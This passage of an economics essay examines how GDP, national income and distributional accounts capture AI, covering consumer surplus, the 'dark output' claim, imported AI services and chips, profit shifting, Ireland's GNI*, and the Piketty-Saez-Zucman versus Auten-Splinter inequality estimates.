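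Even at face value, the $183 billion is only about 0.6 percent of American GDP, and the increase over the year is about 0.2 percent of GDP. If these estimates are roughly right, free and cheap AI is already valuable to consumers, but not enough to amount to a productivity boom that GDP misses.

### Why keep the benefits outside GDP

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that GDP measures production, not well-being, and consider this the reason for a second measure, GDP-B. They think statistical offices could either publish it separately or use its methods in official GDP.

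It seems better to publish estimates of AI's full benefit to users separately from GDP. GDP values a cup of coffee at its price, say $3, even if the customer would have paid $5. A total that included the whole benefit of AI but only the price of coffee would be hard to interpret. It would also be harder to compare over time, because nobody measured what radio and television were worth to people when they first appeared.

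Adding $183 billion to GDP as consumption would also require an equal entry on the income side, for income that nobody had received in money. A labor share of 50 percent would then fall to about 49.7 percent, with no change in anyone's pay or any company's profit.

Some of the surplus may also be in GDP already. Nearly half of the people in the March survey used AI for work. When it helps them produce more, their employers' sales include the extra output, and their pay may reflect it.

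Paul Schreyer of the OECD, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote, recommends satellite accounts, which cover activities outside GDP using definitions compatible with it. He treats people who use free digital services as producing leisure services for themselves. Free AI would then be grouped with cooking and cleaning, which the United States already values in a separate household production account.

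### The "dark output" claim

*AI Dark Output*, an essay from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, makes the much larger claim that output the accounts miss or badly distort could become most of the economy. It divides this "dark output" into work that AI takes over from people and new work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Suppose a firm stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI. GDP does not change as long as the firm still sells the same goods for the same money, because the service was an intermediate purchase. The saving appears as the firm's profit. SemiAnalysis uses this as its main business example and mistakenly concludes that GDP falls by $9,990.

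The answer changes if the buyer is not a firm using the service to make something it sells:

| Former buyer of the $10,000 service | Nominal GDP | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, as a current cost | No change | No change |
| Household | −$9,990 | −$9,990, unless the price index treats the AI service as the same product |
| Government agency | −$9,990 | −$9,990 if statisticians use cost; no change if they count cases |

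These are the immediate effects, before anyone spends the money saved or finds new work. SemiAnalysis has a stronger example in a simple will, which costs a family $150 from a lawyer and $0.50 from AI. In this case most of the recorded output could disappear, although the family still gets a will.

The same distinction applies to work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. SemiAnalysis describes literature reviews that used to cost $2,000 and now cost $2, so people can do one before every project. If a firm's reviews lead to more or better products, its sales should show at least part of the benefit, though a price index may miss an improvement in quality. If the reviews don't affect what the firm sells, it is hard to see what output GDP is missing. By contrast, a person who uses AI to plan a holiday gains something that GDP leaves out.

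Economists tested a similar claim in the 2010s, when some people blamed uncounted digital services for slow productivity growth. Missing output can explain a slowdown only if the error is growing. Byrne (2016) found considerable mismeasurement, including of free services, but no evidence that it had worsened since the early 2000s. Syverson (2016) found that the slowdown had affected dozens of countries and that its size was unrelated to how much digital technology they produced or used. AI could still be different, but people who make this claim about it would have to show that the uncounted output is growing fast enough to matter.

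SemiAnalysis does not yet have such evidence. Its headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labor cost of tasks that current AI might take over or assist with, which the essay calls "exposed labor, not missing output". Most of the evidence for this figure shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them. An estimate of missing output would have to start with the tasks AI has actually taken over and exclude those whose results firms still sell.

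## Following AI purchases and profits across borders

When one firm buys AI from another, the purchase cancels out in GDP only if both firms are in the same country. If the firm in case A buys its AI service from a foreign company for the same 200, it still pays 300 in wages and keeps a surplus of 500. But the AI company's value added of 200, including the pay of its two engineers, now counts toward another country's GDP.

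Home GDP is therefore 800, and labor's share is 37.5 percent. With a domestic AI company, the share was lower, at 32 percent, even though workers earned 20 more in total. Adding up spending also gives a GDP of 800. If households consume the whole 1,000, statisticians subtract imports of 200, and the country has to borrow 200 abroad or sell assets. If the country pays by exporting goods worth 200, households consume 800, and exports and imports cancel.

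### Who owns the supplier

GDP depends on where the AI company produces, while national income also depends on who owns it. In case A, the company earns 60 after depreciation: a normal return of 40 and pure profit of 20. If home residents own the foreign supplier, this 60 is their income from abroad. If foreigners own a domestic supplier, the 60 is income owed to them and is not part of the home country's national income.

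| Supplier's location | Home | Abroad | Abroad | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's owners | Residents | Foreigners | Residents | Foreigners |
| GDP | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Gross national income (GNI) | 1,000 | 800 | 860 | 940 |
| minus depreciation | 220 | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| = national income | 780 | 700 | 760 | 720 |
| Compensation | 320 | 300 | 300 | 320 |
| Labor share of GDP | 32% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 32% |
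| Labor share of national income | 41% | 43% | 39% | 44% |

When a country's residents own its foreign AI supplier, its GDP is 200 lower but its national income is only 20 lower, which is the amount paid to the foreign engineers. Its labor share of national income is the lowest of the four because residents receive all the profit, while foreign engineers do some of the work.

Real suppliers are harder to assign to one country. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the data centers behind one AI system may be in several countries, which makes it hard to say where the investment and capacity belong. They call for more detailed trade statistics and for tables that trace purchases between industries across countries. Statistical agencies would also have to start collecting data on the AI services that firms buy.

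Even with perfect trade statistics, a larger problem would remain, because the home accounts would not show whether the foreign supplier had used less labor or only paid less for it. Fifty foreign clerks who earn 4 each could do the same work for 200 without any AI, and home GDP would again be 800, compensation 300 and surplus 500.

### How a cheaper supplier can look like higher productivity

Price indexes can make this kind of labor-cost arbitrage look like productivity growth. Suppose a firm with sales of 1,000 pays a contractor 300 for office work, then switches to a supplier that does the same work for 200. Neither supplier has changed its price, so a statistician who follows each one separately records no price drop and concludes that the firm now buys a third less. The firm's real value added seems to rise from 700 to 800, although it uses the same services as before.

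What happens to total GDP depends on where the new supplier is. The old contractor here is domestic, and neither supplier buys anything from other firms:

| Real value added | Before | After, as recorded | After, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New supplier is domestic** | | | |
| Firm | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| Supplier | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **New supplier is foreign** | | | |
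| Firm | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| Domestic supplier | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 800 | 700 |

With two domestic suppliers, the errors for the firm and its supplier cancel, as they do when statisticians miss a fall in AI prices. A foreign supplier's error appears in another country's accounts, so home GDP is 100 too high.

If the contractor's former staff find new work and produce 300, recorded real GDP is 1,100, which implies 10 percent growth even though the correct figure is still 1,000. The owners gain 100, and the country can buy more with its income. Because this gain comes from a cheaper import, it belongs in a measure of real income, not real output.

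### Offshoring bias in American manufacturing

Economists call this error offshoring bias. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2010), in *Offshoring and the State of American Manufacturing*, estimated its size for the years 1997 to 2007, when imports rose from under 17 percent of the materials that American manufacturers used to 25 percent. They used a formula by Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura:

bias in the price index = (1 + measured inflation) × market share gained by the cheaper supplier × its discount.

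Their example is a hypothetical chemical that costs $10 an ounce from an American supplier and $6 from a Chinese one. Once the Chinese supplier has 30 percent of the market, buyers pay an average of $8.80, or 12 percent less than before. The formula gives the same 12 percent (0.3 × 0.4), while the official index would show no change.

Import data show the gain in market share, but nobody systematically records the discount. BLS collects import prices and domestic prices in separate samples, so they cannot be compared directly. Houseman and colleagues therefore compared the prices of imports from poorer countries with those from advanced countries, assuming that American costs resemble those of other advanced countries. They also tried discounts from case studies and the business press, such as a finding that Chinese plants charged about 40 percent less than American ones for identical semiconductor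 wafers.

| Annual growth, 1997–2007 | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, all manufacturing | 1.23% | 1.05–1.16% |
| TFP, without computers and electronics | 0.67% | 0.52–0.61% |
| Real value added, all manufacturing | 2.82% | 2.31–2.61% |
| Real value added, without computers and electronics | 0.86% | 0.44–0.68% |

Outside computers and electronics, a fifth to a half of the recorded growth in value added may have reflected cheaper purchases. The uncorrected figures are based on the assumption that import prices rose as fast as domestic prices. In the official data, import prices rose faster, which is odd for a period when buyers were switching to foreign suppliers to save money.

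A cheaper import may also be lower quality, so part of the discount may not be a saving. To reduce this problem, Houseman and colleagues looked only at cases where an importer seemed to switch from an advanced country to a poorer one for the same narrowly defined product. The discounts shrank but were still large, and the estimated bias in TFP growth fell from 0.18 to 0.11 percentage points. This comparison still lacks American prices, so the estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of its exact size.

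BLS proposed fixing the problem by asking buyers what they pay for an input, regardless of who supplies it. That would have corrected the industry figures but not published GDP growth, which statisticians calculate from spending. Fukao and Arai (2012), in *Offshoring Bias in Japan's Manufacturing Sector*, raised the same concern for Japan, where manufacturers may get unusually low prices from their own foreign affiliates.

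The formula also applies to AI, but the manufacturing estimates do not. Chinese factories offered discounts of perhaps 30 to 50 percent. In the SemiAnalysis example, $10 of AI replaces a $10,000 service, a discount of 99.9 percent. At that discount, imported AI that won only 5 percent of a market would bias the price index by 5 percent. Services are also harder to track than goods. When Houseman and colleagues wrote, BLS collected no price data on imported business services.

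In case A, the firm replaces its own staff with AI, so a buyers' survey would have no earlier supplier's price to use. Statisticians would have to compare the AI bill with the clerks' pay. If they valued the imported service at the 300 that the clerks cost, real GDP would be 700 instead of 800. The home economy would then show no productivity gain, which is reasonable, because the saving in labor and capital took place at the foreign supplier.

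This may matter less for the United States than it did with factory goods, because many of the largest AI companies are American. Countries that buy most of their AI abroad have more reason to worry about their GDP.

### Why imported chips add little to GDP

The United States imports most of its AI hardware. If a company spends 100 on a data center, including 70 on foreign servers, investment rises by 100, imports rise by 70 and GDP rises by 30. Statisticians subtract the imported servers only because investment already includes them, so buying them does not reduce GDP.

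Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American companies design most AI chips, mainly Asian companies manufacture them, and much of the server assembly takes place abroad. In the first nine months of 2025, the United States imported almost twice as much server equipment by value as a year earlier, largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

In the first quarter of 2025, investment in information technology contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualized GDP growth before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points afterward. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it made up about 20 percent of growth over the nine months. The investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that AI investment contributed 70 percent of growth in the first half of the year, but it did not subtract imports. Claims that AI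 was sustaining the whole economy therefore depended heavily on leaving out imports.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July, made a similar calculation for later quarters. The Federal Reserve's data for the note show how much each item contributed to annualized growth, in percentage points:

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
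|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Data center buildings | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Power facilities | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Computers and related equipment | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Net exports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.73 |

GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so the 0.73 points were about a third of all growth. But computers contributed only 0.14 points after subtracting imports. Most of the total was software, which includes much besides AI. From the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, imports offset about two-thirds of computer investment's contribution to growth.

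The trade data do not separate computers that firms install from those that households buy, so Soto and colleagues counted only part of the trade in computers, based on capital goods' share of the country's total trade in capital and consumer goods. This may be one reason their totals for the first three quarters of 2025 (0.50, 1.01 and 0.42 points) are well above those of Carpinelli and colleagues, though the two calculations also cover different kinds of investment.

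They also subtracted only imports of computers and parts. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios. Computer hardware was only about half of these products, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Some of the 0.73 points may therefore be foreign production too.

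The third quarter of 2026 followed the same pattern. Economist Menzie Chinn reports in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that BEA's November revision raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and that their contributions to growth were about equal in size.

Imported chips affect GDP more once they are running. A data center in the United States produces American value added wherever its chips were made, and little of that value added is pay. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to operate. At those rates, a year's rent exceeds the installation cost, and nearly all of the rent is gross operating surplus.

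By one estimate, AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the construction of data centers has. This assumes that the servers are always in use, that customers pay list prices and that most of the services go to final users. The last assumption is doubtful for sales to ordinary firms, which use AI as an intermediate input. It is safer for computing that AI companies rent to train models, which counts as investment, and for sales to foreign customers, which count as exports. American exports of computer services, including cloud computing, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11 percent from a year earlier.

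Carpinelli and colleagues also warn that the accounts may miss some of what American chip designers earn. Suppose an American company designs a server worth 100, a foreign factory builds it for 60, and an American data center buys it. If the accounts record an import of 100 and an export of design work worth 40, net imports are 60. If the designer reports the 40 as profit of a foreign subsidiary, net imports are 100 and American GDP is 40 lower, although the engineers did the same work in the same place.

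### Profits that follow the ownership of intangible assets

Profit shifting means reporting profit in a country with low taxes when people and equipment elsewhere earned it. Intangible assets such as patents and AI models suit this purpose because a company can move their ownership to another country by signing a contract, without moving any people or equipment. Tax authorities also find it hard to check the price at which one part of a company sells or rents these assets to another. This is especially hard for an AI model that nobody outside the company has bought.

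Suppose the domestic AI company in case A transfers its model to a subsidiary abroad that has no staff, and then pays the subsidiary 50 a year to use it. The payment counts as an import. The AI company's surplus falls from 180 to 130, GDP falls from 1,000 to 950, and labor's share rises from 32 to 33.7 percent, even though nobody's work or pay has changed. GNI is still 1,000, because the subsidiary's profit belongs to the parent company and counts as income from abroad.

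Economists can undo such a shift by dividing a company's worldwide profit among countries with a formula based on where it pays its staff and makes its sales. If a company has 80 percent of its payroll and 60 percent of its sales in the United States, a formula that weights them equally assigns 70 percent of its profit there. The formula works less well for a company that has replaced most of its staff with AI, since its payroll is then weak evidence of where it produces.

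*Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* (Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an average of 38 percent of the income attributed to American direct investment abroad between 1982 and 2016 should count as earned in the United States. Shifted profits grew rapidly from the mid-1990s to 2010 and have since declined. Counting these profits in the United States reduces the measured trade deficit, raises productivity growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and lowers labor's share of income.

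Profit shifting hides some capital income from GDP, so the official labor share is too high. Correcting for this would lower labor's share, whereas the corrections that Smith and colleagues made for business owners' relabeled pay raise it. Profit shifting can also distort the trend. If the AI company in the example brought its model home, GDP would return to 1,000 and labor's share would fall by 1.7 points without any further automation.

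### Ireland's modified national income

Ireland shows what happens in a small country where foreign companies place such assets. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports in *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* that GDP grew by 8.0 percent that year. Output grew by 14.5 percent in industries dominated by multinationals but by only 2.2 percent in domestic industries (CSO, 2026).

GNI excludes the profit that goes to foreign owners but includes the depreciation of assets they have moved to Ireland. Suppose a foreign company gives its Irish subsidiary an AI model that earns 100 a year, loses 60 a year in value and requires no Irish staff. GDP rises by 100. The 40 left after depreciation is profit that belongs to the foreign parent, so GNI rises by 60, although no Irish resident is richer.

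The CSO therefore publishes modified gross national income (GNI*). It subtracts from GNI the depreciation on intellectual property that multinationals have moved to Ireland and on aircraft owned by leasing companies. It also subtracts the profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland while their shareholders live elsewhere. In the example, the subsidiary adds nothing to GNI*.

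In 2025 Irish GDP was €607 billion at constant prices, GNI was €432 billion and GNI* was €337 billion, according to the CSO. GNI* grew by 4.7 percent, slightly more than half as fast as GDP. Labor's share of GNI* is 1.8 times its share of GDP, so if workers received 30 percent of GDP, they would receive 54 percent of GNI*.

AJ Bell's *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* reports that Irish GDP fell by 7.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, less than the 13 percent first estimated. Modified domestic demand, which measures spending by households, government and investors excluding distortions caused by multinationals, rose by 0.3 percent.

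GNI* is an Irish measure, but any country can subtract all depreciation from GNI to get net national income. In the example, this also removes the whole 100. Ireland's net national income was €307 billion in 2025 and grew by 6.2 percent. It still differs noticeably from GNI*, partly because it includes the profits of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland.

A milder version of the headquarters problem affects every country with large listed companies. When an American AI company pays dividends to foreign shareholders, statisticians subtract the payment from American national income. When it keeps the profit to buy more chips, the whole amount counts as American income, even though foreigners own some of the shares.

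## Assigning capital income to households

National accounts can show how much a country's residents earn from capital, but not which residents earn it. Labor's share of income does not show this either, because income that moves from labor to capital does not always move from poorer people to richer ones. For example, a retired clerk with a pension lives partly on capital income, while a senior engineer may live entirely on pay.

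In the clerks' economy before AI, labor earned 600 and capital earned 300 after depreciation. In case A, they earn 320 and 460. Suppose the richest tenth of people receives 30 percent of all pay. The table compares the outcomes if this group also owns 70 percent of the capital and if everyone owns an equal share. These percentages are illustrative.

| Income of the top tenth | Before AI | Case A |
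|---|---|---|
| Pay | 180 | 96 |
| Capital income, if it owns 70 percent | 210 | 322 |
| = share of all income | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Capital income, if ownership is equal | 30 | 46 |
| = share of all income | 23.3% | 18.2% |

Labor's share of net income falls from 67 to 41 percent whether capital ownership is equal or concentrated. With equal ownership, the top tenth's share of income falls because its advantage was in pay, which is now a smaller part of income. The income of the other nine-tenths still falls slightly, from 690 to 638, because the 48 displaced people produce nothing. With concentrated ownership, the income of the other nine-tenths falls from 510 to 362.

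### How distributional accounts are built

Distributional national accounts assign all national income to households by income group. The best-known American version, *Distributional National Accounts* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2018), has estimates going back to 1913. The main competing estimates are by Gerald Auten, then at the Treasury Department, and David Splinter, of the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation.

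Both teams start with samples of individual tax returns, which cover high incomes much better than surveys do. But as Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, point out, tax returns now account for only about 60 percent of national income. The economists take the missing amounts from BEA's totals and divide each one using some indicator:

household's part = national total × household's share of the indicator.

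Auten and Splinter allocate the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves mainly according to property tax deductions, and employer health insurance according to the amounts on wage forms. They use surveys to allocate most benefits other than Social Security, and tax audits to allocate income that people hide.

Profits that companies keep are harder to assign to households. If the AI company in case A spends its whole net profit of 60 on more chips, none of it appears on shareholders' tax returns. About half of American corporate stock is in pension funds and other retirement accounts, up from 4 percent in 1960, so roughly 30 of the 60 would be assigned to people with retirement savings. Most of the rest belongs to people who own shares directly, but the United States has no register that links companies to their shareholders, so economists have to infer who owns the shares from dividends,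 share sales and estimates of wealth.

For 2019, Auten and Splinter's steps change the income share of the top 1 percent as follows:

| Income included | Share of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|
| Tax returns, without capital gains | 18.0% |
| After correcting the sample, income definitions and family size | 15.4% |
| After adding retained profits, benefits from employers and other untaxed income | 13.8% |
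| After adding government benefits | 12.0% |
| After subtracting taxes and adding public services and the deficit | 8.8% |

Much of the first drop comes from adjusting for the decline in marriage. Couples usually file one return, and marriage has declined far more among people with low and middle incomes than at the top. The number of returns has therefore grown faster than the number of people, and the top 1 percent of returns covers more than 1 percent of the population. Auten and Splinter define their groups by the number of people instead.

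The last two rows show how the top tenth's share depends on whether income is measured before or after taxes and benefits. Suppose the government in case A collects 96 in tax on capital income and pays 2 to each of the 48 idle clerks, none of whom is in the top tenth. With concentrated ownership, the top tenth's share is still 53.6 percent before taxes and benefits, but it is 45.0 percent after them, not far above its level before AI.

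### Two estimates for the top 1 percent

The teams use the same kind of tax data and aim at the same total, but they reach very different results. These are the top 1 percent's shares of national income:

| | 1979 | 2019 | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taxes, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| Before taxes, Auten and Splinter | 9.4% | 13.8% | 4.4 |
| After taxes, Piketty and colleagues | 8.5% | 15.1% | 6.6 |
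| After taxes, Auten and Splinter | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.4 |

They also disagree about how much the bottom half's income grew. In the 2018 accounts, its average inflation-adjusted income before taxes stayed at about $16,000 from 1980 to 2014. Auten and Splinter find that it rose 40 percent per person between 1979 and 2019, and 66 percent after taxes and benefits.

Nobody disputes that the income on tax returns has become much more concentrated. The disagreement is about income that does not appear there. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment that shares its title with the article it criticizes, calculate how much each item contributes:

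gap in the top share = size of the item × difference in the part assigned to the top 1 percent.

| Item | Size, percent of national income | Part to top 1 percent, Auten and Splinter | Part to top 1 percent, Piketty and colleagues | Gap in 2019, points | Gap in rise since 1979, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | 11% | 65% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Tax-exempt income of S corporations | 1.7 | 28% | 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
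| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 11% | 28% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Income inside retirement accounts | 6.7 | 6% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Retained corporate profits | 3.1 | 28% | 33% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6 | 7% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Together these items explain about 70 percent of the gap in 2019 and 75 percent of the gap in the rise.

### Depreciation that exists only for tax purposes

The largest item, excess depreciation, could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a partnership buys chips for 300 that lose 100 of their value a year, and earns 250 in the first year from renting them out. If tax law lets it deduct the whole 300 at once, it reports a loss of 50. BEA subtracts only the true depreciation of 100 and records an income of 150. The difference of 200 is the excess depreciation, which distributional accounts have to assign to households.

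Piketty and colleagues assign the business income hidden by excess tax depreciation to partners, first to those who report losses and then in proportion to reported profits. Auten and Splinter assign it according to depreciation and similar write-offs on individual tax returns, only 5 percent of which come from partnerships. As a result, they assign 78 percent of the income according to the deductions of sole proprietors, a group that includes ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. In BEA and tax totals, however, partnerships account for all of the excess, and sole proprietors deduct slightly less than their true depreciation.

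The criticism is convincing on this item. Piketty and colleagues cannot trace every partnership to its owners, and about 30 percent of partnership income does not go directly to individuals. But even if they assign that part to broad financial wealth, including pensions, the top 1 percent receives 55 percent of the excess, five times the share Auten and Splinter assign to it. With this change alone, Auten and Splinter's series would rise by 5.5 points instead of 4.4.

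The similar item for S corporations is less certain. BEA has since lowered its estimate of these companies' profits, which reduces that gap from 0.5 to 0.3 points.

### Tax evasion, pensions and wealth

Auten and Splinter originally emphasized tax evasion most. They argue that Piketty and colleagues assign hidden business income in proportion to reported profits, although audits find much of it on returns that report losses. Splinter repeated the point in his reply to an earlier version of the comment, in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He says Piketty and colleagues' method assigns the top 1 percent nearly half of underreported business income, while his own assigns them 16 percent of all underreported income. Piketty and colleagues answer that random audits examine sole proprietors thoroughly but hardly look at partnerships and S corporations,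 where the rich earn much of their business income.

The argument over evasion is mostly about the level of inequality. In the 2026 calculation, evasion accounts for only 0.2 points of the 3.8-point gap between the two estimates of the rise. Auten and Splinter's own comparison made evasion look more important because it combined evasion with legally untaxed business income.

Piketty and colleagues also object that Auten and Splinter assign part of the income inside retirement accounts to people with unfunded pensions. These pensions, mainly promised to government workers, have no assets behind them and so earn no investment income. Auten and Splinter had found that Piketty and colleagues' 2018 accounts mistakenly used transfers between retirement accounts as a guide to who earned income, which raised the top share. Piketty and colleagues corrected this in 2020, though Auten and Splinter consider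 the correction incomplete.

Wealth data offer a partial check. In the 2024 version of their comment, Piketty and colleagues calculate that the top 1 percent's share of taxed capital income rose from 22 to 45 percent between 1979 and 2019. Auten and Splinter's assumptions imply that its share of untaxed capital income fell from 21 to 16 percent over the same period, while every major series shows wealth becoming more concentrated. Splinter replied that falling interest rates reduce what bondholders earn on a given amount of wealth, and that the comparison leaves out most income from private businesses. When he includes that income, the top 1 percent's share of capital income other than housing rises by 5 percentage points from 1989 to 2019. This is about two-thirds of the rise in its share of wealth, so his reply weakens the objection but does not fully answer it.

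### Taxes and services that nobody receives as cash

National income includes sales taxes, although no worker or owner receives them as income. Auten and Splinter add these taxes to the income of the people who pay them when they shop, and subtract them again when calculating income after taxes. If a family pays 5 in tax on its groceries, its income before taxes is 5 higher than it would be without the tax. Piketty and colleagues instead scale up everyone's income by the same percentage. That seems preferable for this purpose, since a higher tax on bread should not make poor families look richer.

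Public services are harder to assign. Spending on schools could reasonably go to families with children, but there is no obvious way to divide the benefit of defense among households. Government spending on defense, schools, roads and similar services amounted to 15.7 percent of national income in 2019. Auten and Splinter assign half of it equally to everyone, about $4,500 a person, and half in proportion to income after taxes. Piketty and colleagues assign it all in proportion to income, so that it does not affect inequality. The choice of method changes the top 1 percent's share in 2019 by about 1.5 percentage points.

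Other researchers' results fall between those of the two teams. Auten and Splinter report that the Congressional Budget Office, which counts capital gains when people sell assets, estimates that the top 1 percent's share of pre-tax income rose from 9 to 16 percent between 1979 and 2019. In their review of the field, *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) conclude that any comprehensive measure requires controversial choices. For AI, the safest approach is to compare how the two teams' series change. If they move together, the result does not depend on these choices.

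Neither series tracks the same people over time. Only about 40 percent of people in the top 1 percent in a given year stay there for all of the next three years, according to research that Auten and Splinter cite. If AI ruined some wealthy business owners and made an equal number of engineers as rich as those owners had been, the top share would not change.

### Profits that an AI company keeps

BEA publishes official statistics on the distribution of personal income, which, unlike national income, includes government benefits and leaves out the profits that companies keep.

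In case A, net capital income rises by 160. If the two companies keep all of it to buy equipment, personal income is 620, made up of 320 in pay and the same 300 of capital income as before. With concentrated ownership, the top tenth's share of personal income rises from 43.3 to 49.4 percent, while its share of national income rises to 53.6 percent. BEA's figures would show more than half of the increase in inequality, but only because pay fell, since they would exclude the additional profit.

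Using the profit to buy back shares would not change this. Shareholders who sold would receive cash, but the accounts treat the cash as payment for an asset, not as income.

BEA also publishes a research series that follows OECD guidance so that countries can compare their results. This series also leaves the profit that companies keep out of household income, because the international accounts treat it as the companies' saving.

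Distributional national accounts include retained profits but can assign them to the wrong people. Auten and Splinter assign three-quarters of the profit on directly held shares according to dividends and one-quarter according to realized capital gains. If an AI company pays no dividends and its founder sells no shares, their method assigns the founder's part of the profit to shareholders of other companies. Piketty and colleagues give dividends less weight and raise the wealth of the 400 richest Americans to match the Forbes list. They estimate that Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg alone had about $16 billion in such profits in 2019, nearly all of which Auten and Splinter's method would assign to others. But a very rich founder outside the top 400 could still be missing from Piketty and colleagues' figures.

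They accept that people can reasonably disagree about retained profits, and they propose a register that links all American businesses to their final owners. Researchers in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden already use such links. Until the United States has them, the total of retained profits is much more reliable than estimates of how it is divided among households. The total includes profits retained by American companies' foreign affiliates, so it counts profit booked abroad.

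### How soon the figures appear

| | Profit a company keeps | Most recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| BEA's distribution of personal income | Left out | Provisional for 2024; an early estimate for 2025 |
| Auten and Splinter's article | Included, mainly according to dividends | 2019 |
| Piketty and colleagues' annual accounts | Included, according to estimated share ownership | Version of February 2022 |
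| Realtime Inequality | Included | Quarterly and monthly |

BEA's latest national figures, published in June in *Distribution of Personal Income* (BEA 2026), show that the top fifth of households received 52.8 percent of personal income in 2024. An experimental estimate for 2025, which uses machine learning to extend past patterns, puts the share at 52.7 percent. The 2025 estimate covers only fifths of the population, so it would not show income moving from well-paid professionals to billionaires within the top fifth. Even for 2024, BEA gives only ranges for the shares of the top 1 and 5 percent, because it does not yet have the tax data that determine them.

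One number is not enough to describe the distribution of income in BEA's figures. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, reports that the top tenth's share of income in 2024 was the highest since 2000. Yet BEA's *Distribution of U.S. Personal Income* (2026) finds that low-income households gained relatively more from economic growth between 2000 and 2024. These findings can both be true if the groups in the middle gained less.

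Piketty and colleagues refer readers to the website Realtime Inequality for quarterly and monthly series. These estimates come out before tax returns for the same months are available, so they must rely on older information about who owns what. They should accurately show how a jump in total profits affects each group if ownership has not changed. They are less likely to show that AI shares have moved to new owners, and later tax data could change the results.

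### Why rising share prices are not national income

AI can also make shareholders richer without raising current profits, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect in later years. National income excludes these gains because, as Splinter argues in a paper that TaxProf Blog quotes, an asset generates income only when it contributes to the current year's production.

The AI company in case A earns 60 a year after depreciation. If investors expect this to continue forever and require a return of 5 percent, the company is worth 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200. If they come to expect 80 a year instead, its value rises to 1,600. Its owners gain 400, more than half of the economy's net income, although nobody has produced anything more. The table, which assumes concentrated ownership, shows what would happen if this gain counted as income, and if the price fell back the next year.

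| | Gains left out | Gain of 400 counted | Loss of 400 counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 780 | 1,180 | 380 |
| Labor's share | 41% | 27% | 84% |
| Top tenth's share | 53.6% | 59.2% | 36.3% |

Workers earn 320 in every column. A total that included gains would mostly reflect stock prices, and a crash would raise labor's share even though workers earned no more. If the company did earn the higher profits, they would also count twice, once when the share price rose and again when the company earned them.

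Some capital gains reflect profit that a company has already earned. If the AI company keeps its profit of 60 and buys chips with it, its shares should be worth about 60 more. Distributional accounts already include that 60 as retained profit, which is why Auten and Splinter remove capital gains from the tax data before adding retained profit.

Tax returns record a gain only when the owner sells, and then show many years of growth as one year's income. Piketty and colleagues put the top 1 percent's share of the income on tax returns in 2019 at 17.6 percent without realized gains and 21.1 percent with them. The gains of founders who never sell do not appear at all. Counting gains as they accrue would include them, but Auten and Splinter note that the resulting series is more volatile. It also puts the top 1 percent's share several points higher on average, partly because of other differences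 in method.

There is still a case for counting capital gains as income. Economists have long used a broader definition, Haig-Simons income, which equals what people consume plus the change in their wealth. By this definition, an AI founder whose shares have doubled has a very large income, which fits most people's idea of who is gaining. Gomez (2025), in *Macro Perspectives on Income Inequality*, finds important limitations in this definition and the usual alternatives when he compares them with an ideal called Hicksian income, which reflects a person's ability to consume now or save for later consumption.

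The two ideas differ most when interest rates change. If investors' required return falls from 5 to 4 percent, the AI company's value rises from 1,200 to 1,500 while its profit stays at 60 a year. An owner who sells can consume more, but one who keeps the shares for life still receives 60 a year. A young worker saving for retirement must pay a quarter more for the same future income. Haig-Simons income includes the owner's full 300 gain whether or not the owner sells.

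These gains are therefore easier to find in wealth statistics than in income accounts. CBS News, citing Federal Reserve data, reports that the top 1 percent of households held about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. That was 31.7 percent of all household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989. A 5 percent rise in the value of those holdings would equal $2.75 trillion, or more than 9 percent of 2024 GDP, and none of it would appear in national income.

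## Applying the tests to the United States, 2023 to 2026

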